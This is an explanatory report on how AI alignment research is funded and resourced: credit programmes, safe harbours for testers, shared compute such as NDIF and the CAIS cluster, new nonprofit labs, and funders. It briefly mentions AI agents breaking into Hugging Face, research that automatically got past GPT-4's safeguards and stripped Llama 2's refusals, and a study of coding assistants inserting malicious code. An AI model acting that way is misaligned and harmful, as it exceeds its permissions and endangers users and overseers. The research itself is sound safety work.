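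It is hard to know how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the cases anonymous and drew on informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research, which left out anyone the rules had deterred. They also found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcement. The rules may more often affect what people choose to study, since a cautious researcher can avoid the risk of suspension by picking a harmless topic.

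The companies cite cost and safety to defend their limits. Anthropic says it could not sustain a free programme of this size if it answered every applicant or gave out unreleased models, which it reserves for a few partners who test them before release. It also wants to protect the safety and integrity of its systems. With thousands of applications a month, cost is a convincing reason for the $1,000 limit and the lack of rejection letters. It is a weaker reason for the ban on certain prompts, because Anthropic could charge for vetting or rely on universities to vouch for applicants. Safety is a stronger reason for that ban, since a patient attacker would also write a convincing research proposal.

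### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Without that promise, it could sue them in the United States under laws against unauthorised computer access or getting round copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It could let trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal to anyone it suspends.

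To keep attackers from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues would have each person's conduct examined afterwards. Anyone who caused harm or ignored the reporting rules would get no protection. They also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, an arrangement that Anthropic's and Meta's policies allowed at the time.

This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, which are meant to stop harm while it is happening. Advance approval by a university would help with suspensions, but it would do little for independent researchers, who have the least protection now. The legal commitment therefore seems easy for companies to make, while the technical one would require staff and some tolerance of mistakes. Neither would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule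 out.

Companies had adopted parts of the proposal by late 2026. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though the scope remained unclear. OpenAI still requires researchers in its credit programme to follow its usage policies, and it tells those with suspended accounts to appeal through the help centre.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their software, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside testing, and neither replied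 to its request for comment.

In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers of the most advanced models to give independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate over the tests or findings of evaluators who meet certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which is voluntary but offers companies a way to show that they comply with binding law (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The provision is meant for people evaluating severe risks, so a student with a sycophancy experiment may not qualify.

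American law offers outside researchers limited protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but a HackerOne lawyer told CyberScoop that it may not cover all AI research. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would protect employees who report wrongdoing and create independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These measures could expose unsafe practices, but they would not help outside researchers whose accounts a company had suspended.

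### What the credits have produced

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a count of papers that its credits made possible. Both of Lavinda's coding passes found no reported measure of use or outcome for either programme. Thinking Machines Lab announced its grants only in August 2026, so its grantees have had little time to publish.

Lavinda recommends that programmes report how many recipients ever use their award, how long they take to start, and whether the planned work is still going after, say, 90 days. The companies could report most of this with little extra work, since they presumably already record when an account spends its credits.

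Searching papers for acknowledgements would give a rough count of the publications that used free credits, but many of them would probably have appeared anyway. A research group with a $300,000 grant can easily find another $1,000, and Anthropic suggests that applicants buy credits while they wait. A student with no research budget may be unable to run an experiment without that $1,000. If OpenAI's reviewers act on its preference for people with few resources, its credits should therefore support more research per dollar that would not otherwise have happened.

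Anthropic is unusually well placed to measure that effect. It has thousands of applicants and gives nearly all the successful ones the same amount, so it could choose recipients by lottery from those who meet its standard, then compare what recipients and non-recipients had published two years later. The programme has no mentors, so Ryan Kidd's objection to a lottery at MATS, that weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time, doesn't apply.

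## Shared computing: the NAIRR Pilot, the National Deep Inference Fabric and the CAIS cluster

Researchers who want to study the internals of an open-weight model must run it, usually on rented or borrowed GPUs, the specialised chips used for most AI computing.

### What $8,000 a month pays for

MATS gave each fellow $8,000 a month for compute in autumn 2026. After a winter cohort with up to twice that, it is offering $24,000 for summer 2027, or $8,000 a month again. An hour on one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, cost $2.95 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, $8,000 buys about 2,700 hours, enough to run three or four H100s continuously for a month. The same amount would rent just over one of Nvidia's newer B200s for the month, at $9.52 an hour.

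A fixed dollar budget can lose value quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so the same money bought 28% less computing time. Short-term rentals had sold out. Advertised prices can also differ from what customers pay. In October 2026 customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

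The size of the model largely determines what a researcher can do with the chips. Each parameter normally takes up two bytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

| Parameters in the model | H100s needed to hold it | Cost per hour | How long $8,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | $2.95 | 113 days |
| 70 billion | 2 | $5.90 | 56 days |
| 405 billion | 11 | $32.45 | 10 days |
| 1 trillion | 25 | $73.75 | 4½ days |

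These are minimums, because running a model takes more memory than storing its parameters. Storing the parameters at lower precision can halve the number of chips needed, but may change the behaviour under study.

The sycophancy experiment fits easily within the budget if the model is small. Asking an 8-billion-parameter model 2,000 questions and recording its internal activity should take one chip a few hours and cost about $10. If each retraining attempt took eight chip-hours, it would cost $24, and a month's budget would pay for more than 300 attempts. Running a 405-billion-parameter model for a week, only to ask the questions and record its activity, would cost about $5,500.

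Many academics have less than a MATS fellow. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The median 2025 paper that gave enough detail used the equivalent of four A100s, the generation before the H100. On paper, an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so $8,000 a month rents nearly three times the median paper's computing power. (About half of that year's papers didn't say what they used.)

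In the most recent direct survey of researchers, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) heard from 229 first authors and found that most projects used between one and eight GPUs. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Without that budget, a researcher who needs eleven GPUs for one day can't rent them, even if the department's four are idle for the following week.

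The main argument for sharing chips is that they often sit idle when they aren't shared. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts typical use of individually assigned machines in universities below 30%, because researchers train a model intensively and then spend days studying the results. At 30% use, an H100 that costs $2.95 an hour costs almost $10 for each hour it is used.

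### The NAIRR Pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot allocates time on its partners' computing systems to researchers whose project proposals are accepted. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which contribute computing time, models and data. A group at Cornell used a start-up allocation to build KnotGym, which tests whether AI systems can untie virtual knots.

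The NAIRR Pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also gives a figure of 6,000 students, but none for rejected applications, waiting times or papers.

NSF doesn't give the share of projects on alignment either. Two of the five projects it features are relevant to AI safety: the National Deep Inference Fabric and a University of Louisiana at Lafayette study of whether an attacker can make coding assistants slip malicious code into work that looks normal. The other three concern crop pests, cervical cancer and knots. NSF picked these five as showcases, and the pilot serves all of science, so the true share is probably far below two in five.

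Open applications don't guarantee that the researchers with the fewest resources benefit. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities supplied 71% of the users of national research computers between 2014 and 2023, before the pilot began. OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies privacy software to the pilot, says in *Two Years In* that poorly resourced institutions still make up only a fraction of users. It also learned in the first year that researchers needed training and continuing help as well as a website listing the resources. Some researchers will also need their university's permission, the authorization gap that Lavinda examined.

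The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations center with a partner in Texas. The award covers a single website, coordination among the partners and user support, so the amount of computing available will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute. The future of ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on research computers and approves small requests quickly, is also uncertain because its current award ends in 2027.

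### One request to the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own machines. Researchers elsewhere can run experiments on the models' internals free of charge.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains the system with a small experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. The experiment gives the model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so it may produce "lie" instead of "truth". A remote request for this experiment goes through five steps.

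1. The researcher writes a few lines of code with NNsight, the project's free software, naming the model, the prompt, the neurons to change and the output to keep.
2. NNsight converts the code into a graph, which lists each operation and the point in the model where it belongs, and sends this to NDIF as text. The researcher's laptop never has to hold the model's parameters.
3. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is spread across many chips, each chip receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters.
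4. The model starts processing the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server sets the three neurons to 10 and lets the calculation continue.
5. NDIF stores the output that the researcher asked to keep, and NNsight downloads it. The original model stays unchanged for the next user.

In the sycophancy study, a researcher could use the same method to collect a layer's activity for all 2,000 questions and look for the right answer in it. They could then alter that activity and see whether the model stops giving in to the user.

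On an ordinary research computer, each user reserves chips, loads a private copy of the model and keeps both while thinking about the results. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, loading Llama 3.1 8B took about six seconds, while a standard experiment on 32 prompts took a third of a second. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. Sending a request to NDIF adds a short delay, but in the same tests NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

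The larger saving is in memory. If ten researchers each used the same 70-billion-parameter model 5% of the time, ten private copies would occupy 20 H100s and cost $59 an hour. One shared copy would occupy two H100s, cost $5.90 an hour and be idle half the time. The saving disappears if everyone wants a different model, so NDIF has to choose a few that many people will use.

NDIF listed four main models on its home page in June 2026. It kept two smaller versions of Llama 3.1 ready for use. It described the 405-billion-parameter version and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which presumably means that users must wait for them to load. Its largest machine has eight H200 chips, which can hold either of these larger models but probably not both at full precision. Anyone doing research can sign up for a free account, but the page doesn't list waiting times or refusal rates.

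NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its service or NNsight. This figure overstates the effect of the shared machines, because NNsight also runs on a researcher's own computer. NDIF doesn't say how many of the papers are about alignment, but most presumably study how models work internally, which is useful for alignment even when a paper has another purpose.

The service depends heavily on one government grant. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that NSF awarded the project $9 million. NSF had formally committed $6.2 million of that by the latest amendment described on HigherGov, a database of government awards. Private donors supported some of the team. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for supporting six of them and Manifund's regrantors for supporting another.

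### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lends chips specifically for safety research, so alignment researchers don't have to compete for them with researchers in other fields, such as cancer. Applicants with projects on other subjects have to explain how their work would affect safety.

The cluster's current size is unclear. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page describes 256 A100s, but its user guide, *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, describes 80. At H100 rental prices, 80 GPUs would cost about $2.1 million a year and 256 would cost about $6.6 million. A100s should cost less because they are older and slower.

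Access to the cluster has become harder to get. In 2025 the center accepted new outside applications only from researchers who already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. Its general form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed, and had been primarily for professors because capacity was limited. Requiring a grant is a reasonable way to ration chips without reviewing every proposal from scratch, but it leaves out independent researchers, who are the least likely to have access to a university computer. The center has given people in training programmes limited access to some of the machines.

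Users share the machines through a queue. According to the center's *New Project Approval Form*, a job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and the queue software gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. These rules suit someone testing a small model repeatedly, but a researcher who needs 16 chips for a week needs staff approval.

The center lists about 50 projects. One team found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions. A third showed that a few hundred dollars of retraining could almost eliminate Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests. Two of the eight projects the center describes use machine learning for ordinary cybersecurity, such as detecting malware on Android phones, so the cluster was not used only for alignment research.

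Many of these papers might have appeared without the cluster, since its users included professors at Stanford and Berkeley, who could probably have found computing elsewhere. But at least five of the projects involved David Bau, one of the creators of NDIF. If the cluster helped his group learn what researchers need from a shared service, it has also helped NDIF users who could not have got an account on the cluster.

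### Public computing in Britain and Foresight's hubs

Britain's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers, opened to proposals in July 2025. Researchers on the Alignment Project can also get cloud credits.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, offers grants, office space and private computing through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which have hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub in person. Applicants do not have to request all three kinds of support, but the institute rarely gives money alone.

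This package could suit an independent researcher who has no institution and would benefit from colleagues. The hubs also support work outside alignment, and the latest call includes nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation, and preserving bodies for later revival. Applications closed on 31 October 2026 and reviews take about three months, so the first grants are unlikely before late January.

### What open-weight models add

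This computing would be much less useful for alignment without open-weight models. Researchers can study these models' internals, and because a downloaded copy stays the same, other people can repeat an experiment on it years later. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most.

The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, and the gap may widen. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced chips could delay the next models from two of the leading Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot AI.

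In practice, researchers study models much further behind. The newest of the four models NDIF listed in June 2026 was DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on model internals. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Better models were available to download, but running them took more chips and engineering. Repeating the survey would show whether NDIF has narrowed the gap.

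Researchers can't use NDIF to study closed models unless the models' makers cooperate, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could run the same kind of service themselves. Anthropic already had an internal tool for similar experiments, Garçon, but it needed a separate copy of the model for each user.

### Is compute the main barrier?

More than 500 AI researchers answered a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were more likely to name talent than compute as a reason for a project's success and as a limit on which projects they pursued. Academics spent less on compute than people in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware. In an interview with AIhub, the CSET team added that when researchers had to change their plans, a lack of people or data was more often the reason than a lack of compute. But CSET published the survey in 2023,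 so most of the answers describe work from before the boom in large language models.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues found that, in each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had at least 84% of the total computing power but at most 32% of the citations. After they adjusted for topic, year and conference, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation ranking only 3.5 percentile points higher.

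However, the study only includes completed papers, so it misses students who gave up on studying a 405-billion-parameter model for lack of chips, or never considered it. Researchers also choose questions that fit the machines they have, and a paper on a small model can be widely cited even if it reveals little about large ones. The study therefore shows that researchers can do influential work on modest hardware, but it doesn't show that limiting alignment research to such hardware does little harm.

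A rough budget suggests that labour costs more than compute. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If all four worked full-time for MATS's winter stipend of $6,400 a month, they would cost about $104,000. Running four H100s continuously for the same period would cost $35,000. If the researchers used them 30% of the time and paid only for those hours, the cost would fall to about $10,000. Supervision by a senior researcher would add to the labour cost, though the team might struggle to find one.

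For a typical project, mentors and researchers' time are probably scarcer than chips, as Hobbhahn and others have argued about the field as a whole. But keeping a trillion-parameter model loaded for the same 123 days would cost nearly $220,000, twice as much as the four researchers. NDIF can reduce that cost by sharing the model, but it still needs people to maintain the service and help its users.

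AI agents may also make compute a tighter limit than staff for more projects. If agents can write the code and run fifty versions of the sycophancy experiment overnight, the researcher needs fewer assistants and many more chips. Foresight already asks applicants to put money into computing and automation instead of large teams. An experienced researcher would still have to decide which of the fifty results to follow up.

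## Resolution: one large grant to a nonprofit laboratory

A group benefits from running fifty experiments overnight only if it can pay for them and has people who can tell which results matter. Resolution, a nonprofit laboratory founded in 2026 and first called Sequent, is trying to combine funding and expertise on a large scale. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They include Geoffrey Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

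Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed $108 million to Resolution. It will give as much as $52 million more, depending on how well hiring goes and how much compute the laboratory needs. According to Resolution, the foundation was its only funder at the start and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million. Resolution's guaranteed funding is three times that amount and would pay for 180 average Alignment Project grants. The full $160 million would be more than four times the Alignment Project's total.

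However, Coefficient couldn't simply have funded 180 more grants of the same quality. The institute turned down only 41 of the proposals it shortlisted, and funding those 41 at the average grant size would have cost about $25 million. Spending the rest of the money would have meant going back to the roughly 700 proposals that had failed the first review, or running another call.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If 60 people cost $500,000 each per year, including compute and overheads, the $108 million would last about three and a half years. The other $52 million is conditional on growth, whereas the Alignment Project pays its grantees only after they report on agreed research milestones. The growth conditions keep Coefficient from paying for posts that Resolution can't fill, but they also give Resolution a reason to hire quickly even if its early research is disappointing.

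### Why combine theory with automation?

Resolution's founders argue that frontier companies mostly fix alignment problems as they appear, with methods that work but give little idea of when they will fail. Resolution wants reasons to expect a system that behaves well in training to also behave well on a long, large task that nobody can rehearse.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then change real training to fit those assumptions as closely as possible.

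Debate is one method that might get such a guarantee. Two AI systems argue about a question and a judge decides who is right, so that people can supervise systems that know more than the people do. Game theory might show that both systems do best by being honest, but this helps only if training reaches that outcome, which is a question for learning theory. Irving has worked on debate and Murfet on learning theory, and the founders say their experience of working together is one of the main reasons they teamed up.

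The founders also think that theory makes automated research more reliable. AI agents can produce far more results than people have time to check, and many will be wrong. Suppose agents produce 1,000 promising ideas, of which ten are correct, and an experiment passes all ten but also 5% of the wrong ones, or about 50. If the ideas must also pass a theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, only two or three wrong ideas are likely to remain.

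| Checks applied | Correct ideas left | Wrong ideas left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Experiment | 10 | About 50 | 17% |
| Experiment and theory | 10 | 2 or 3 | 80% |

With experiments alone, researchers would spend most of their time on false leads. Adding theory as a second check helps this much only if it catches mistakes that experiments miss. If both leave out something that matters in large models, a wrong idea can pass both. Resolution concedes that its theories and proofs will describe toy versions of the real problem.

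The founders are not confident that automation will work in time. By the time they launched, AI had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. But they point out that research also depends on choosing which theorems to prove and which definitions to use, and that models were still worse at this than the best people. Their plan therefore relies on experienced researchers to direct the agents.

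### What 60 separate projects cannot do

A single laboratory lets people exchange ideas more often, which matters if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, as the founders fear. Separate groups that share ideas every six months get only six exchanges in three years, while people in one building can talk every day. The Alignment Project could recover some of this advantage cheaply by bringing its grantees together for a month, but it can't move three people from one grant to another when their idea turns out to solve someone else's problem.

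A large laboratory may also find it easier to get access to models. Frontier companies increasingly hold back their strongest models, and Resolution expects them to demand expensive security before sharing one with outsiders. A large laboratory can spread that cost over many lines of research, while a two-person project could not afford it. This is probably the best argument for one big organisation. But a company could still refuse to share its models even if the security were perfect, and it might well refuse a laboratory that had criticised it.

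The savings on software are less convincing. One team can build the tools for running and checking AI agents instead of 60 teams each building their own, but separate groups can also share software, as users of the National Deep Inference Fabric's free code already do. The founders also say that a large organisation will find it easier to raise money. They are probably right, but donors' preferences are weak evidence that a large organisation does better research.

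Resolution still can't fully match the companies on pay or computing. It pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities but can't offer comparable equity. It plans to spend heavily on running AI agents and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs.

### What happens to variety and newcomers?

Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom over what their groups study and whom they hire, so that the laboratory does not become a single team pursuing one idea. The possible subjects range from game theory to the personas that models adopt. However, all the directors will report to Irving, and several of the laboratory's researchers come from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Resolution and the Alignment Project therefore depend partly on the judgement of the same people, and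 both may miss something important if those people have overlooked it.

Newcomers could lose more, because Resolution doesn't plan to recruit or train people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for such people. The experienced researchers Resolution hires may also have less time to supervise MATS fellows or lead new groups. A staff of 80 would equal 13% of the people McAleese counted in technical AI safety in 2025.

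The founders want other organisations to create posts for younger researchers, and Coefficient funds some of this elsewhere. In 2025 it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each, for work in AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient has also transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot. Coefficient can afford both strategies, but an experienced researcher can't mentor and work at Resolution at the same time.

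Resolution could make up for some of the lost variety with its regranting budget, which it calls small and plans to spend on outside alignment research and shared services for the field. Even 5% of the guaranteed money would be $5.4 million, more than Manifund's regrantors had given in three years. But if Resolution's researchers choose the recipients, they may well favour work that resembles their own.

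### Does automation help outsiders?

Resolution expects much of its early automation to consist of instructions and checks for ordinary coding agents that anyone can buy, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A student can use the same agents to run the sycophancy experiment and get a first result in a few days, instead of spending months on programming as was once necessary.

It also rewards people who can afford to keep trying. Suppose one attempt at a proof costs $50 and has a 1% chance of success. A student with $1,000 in credits can make 20 attempts and has an 18% chance of at least one success, while a laboratory that spends $25,000 can make 500 attempts and has a 99% chance. Resolution thinks most of its impact will come from large-scale automation. It originally wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million, and was preparing to raise at least ten times more if the approach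 worked.

The laboratory's advantage shrinks when the hard part is finding the right question, because 500 attempts at the wrong theorem don't help. A student who finds a better definition could still beat it. Checking a formal proof also takes little computation, however much it took to find, so a student could verify and build on Resolution's work if Resolution publishes it, as it normally intends to. Automation will probably let more people take part while widening the gap between them and the richest groups on problems that can be solved through repeated attempts.

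### FAR.AI and Project Tailwind

A laboratory can also grow with money from several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's CSET and the frontier companies' AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Unlike Resolution, it also planned to train newcomers, with more than 20 fellows a year.

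FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence and will help it survive if one of them changes course. This is sensible, but the announcement doesn't break down the $30 million by funder, and one funder could have provided most of it.

Funders can change their minds. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the unpaid part of a grant recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, over public statements that it found objectionable. A researcher with four other funders can keep working after such a decision, but Resolution would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. It hopes to attract other donors after it has shown some success.

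Coefficient is also trying to start more organisations through Project Tailwind, a call launched in September 2026 for people willing to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. The grants come in three sizes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

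| Stage | Grant | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an idea | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Launching an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Growing on a large scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not stated |

Someone with only an idea can apply for the smallest grants before setting up a legal organisation. With the money it has guaranteed to Resolution, Coefficient could test 108 ideas at $1 million each, and then give larger grants to the few that did well. This would support a wider variety of ideas than one laboratory can, if there are enough good founders.

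Tailwind won't help most newcomers directly, because it is looking for people with an unusual record in research, engineering or building organisations. Coefficient thinks many such people work at frontier companies. It advises applicants to talk to existing groups first, and is open to funding a new team inside one of them. Even if Tailwind produces twenty independent laboratories, they will all initially depend on Coefficient for funding.

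### Where the money comes from

Manifund's bulletin estimates how much 13 funders give to AI safety. This includes policy, security and training as well as alignment research.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
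| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

These shares are rough because some money appears twice, when one funder gives to another, and several of the 2026 figures are only targets. Almost half of the expected fall in Coefficient's share comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%. By November the foundation had not published the recipients of its AI grants, and safety researchers had no way to apply.

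Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, though other donors are becoming more important. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

Coefficient Giving itself considers this concentration a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admitted that it had been slow to see the growing value of technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller fund had moved first. It also said it could usually point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best grant in AI safety. One reason is that some good projects don't suit Good Ventures. The estimate is Coefficient's own, made in an appeal to donors.

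Another reason is that many grantees prefer to get less than half their money from any one source. A grantee that keeps to this limit can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures for every extra dollar it gets from someone else. Resolution could hardly have followed this rule, because matching Coefficient's $160 million would have taken slightly more than the $157 million that all the other listed funders gave in 2025.

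### Too few people to give it away

A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Based on the bulletin's figures, they would have directed an average of about $9 million to $19 million each in 2025. If their number hasn't grown, the average for 2026 will be $31 million to $62 million.

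In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main thing holding it back. This makes large grants very attractive, since one investigation can commit $160 million, while distributing the same sum in average Alignment Project grants would take 267 grants. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

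Coefficient has also cut back its review of grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. Faster decisions help researchers plan, but fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

More grantmakers might not be enough, because good projects may also be scarce. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at the foundation before it changed its name, agreed that it had too few staff, but said that when they looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The two shortages can reinforce each other, because a busy grantmaker has little time to help an applicant turn a vague idea into a good project. The former grantmaker described such help as a large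 part of the job.

### Would AI fortunes pay for alignment research?

Berger projected that new giving would reach roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He drew on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the companies' success would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend about 10% of this each year.

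All charities would share the $40 billion, which would add about 6% to the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If AI safety received 2.5% of the new money, it would gain $1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

The 10% rate may be far too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion. Reich was especially worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger answered that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that individual accounts can still pay out nothing for decades, despite that average. But he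 thought that people who expect AI to transform the world soon might give unusually fast.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for a listing on 19 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs.

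The listing released little of this money. Of the 980 million shares in the main offering, existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million, worth just under $2 billion. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. About half of the charitable assets in Berger's projection belong to the OpenAI Foundation and depend on OpenAI's value.

### When outside scrutiny depends on share prices

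In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To help investigate, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if AI fortunes pay for more organisations like Redwood, independent scrutiny of frontier companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth.

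The value of the co-founders' pledge changed quickly with Anthropic's share price during the company's first weeks on the stock market. The shares reached $115, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), then fell below the offer price on 24 November. *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026) linked the fall to wider worries about AI companies' valuations and infrastructure spending.

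| Moment | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| Peak before the fall | $115 | $155 billion |
| Low on 24 November | $75.61 | $102 billion |
| Close on 4 December | $91.88 | $124 billion |

The low comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the December price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

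The pledge lost $53 billion between its peak and its low, nearly 30 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. What remained was still 55 times their expected giving, so a fall of this size needn't reduce funding for alignment research if the donors want to pay for it. The greater danger is that nonprofits will hire staff in expectation of gifts that come late or never, much as Apart did before its crisis in 2025.

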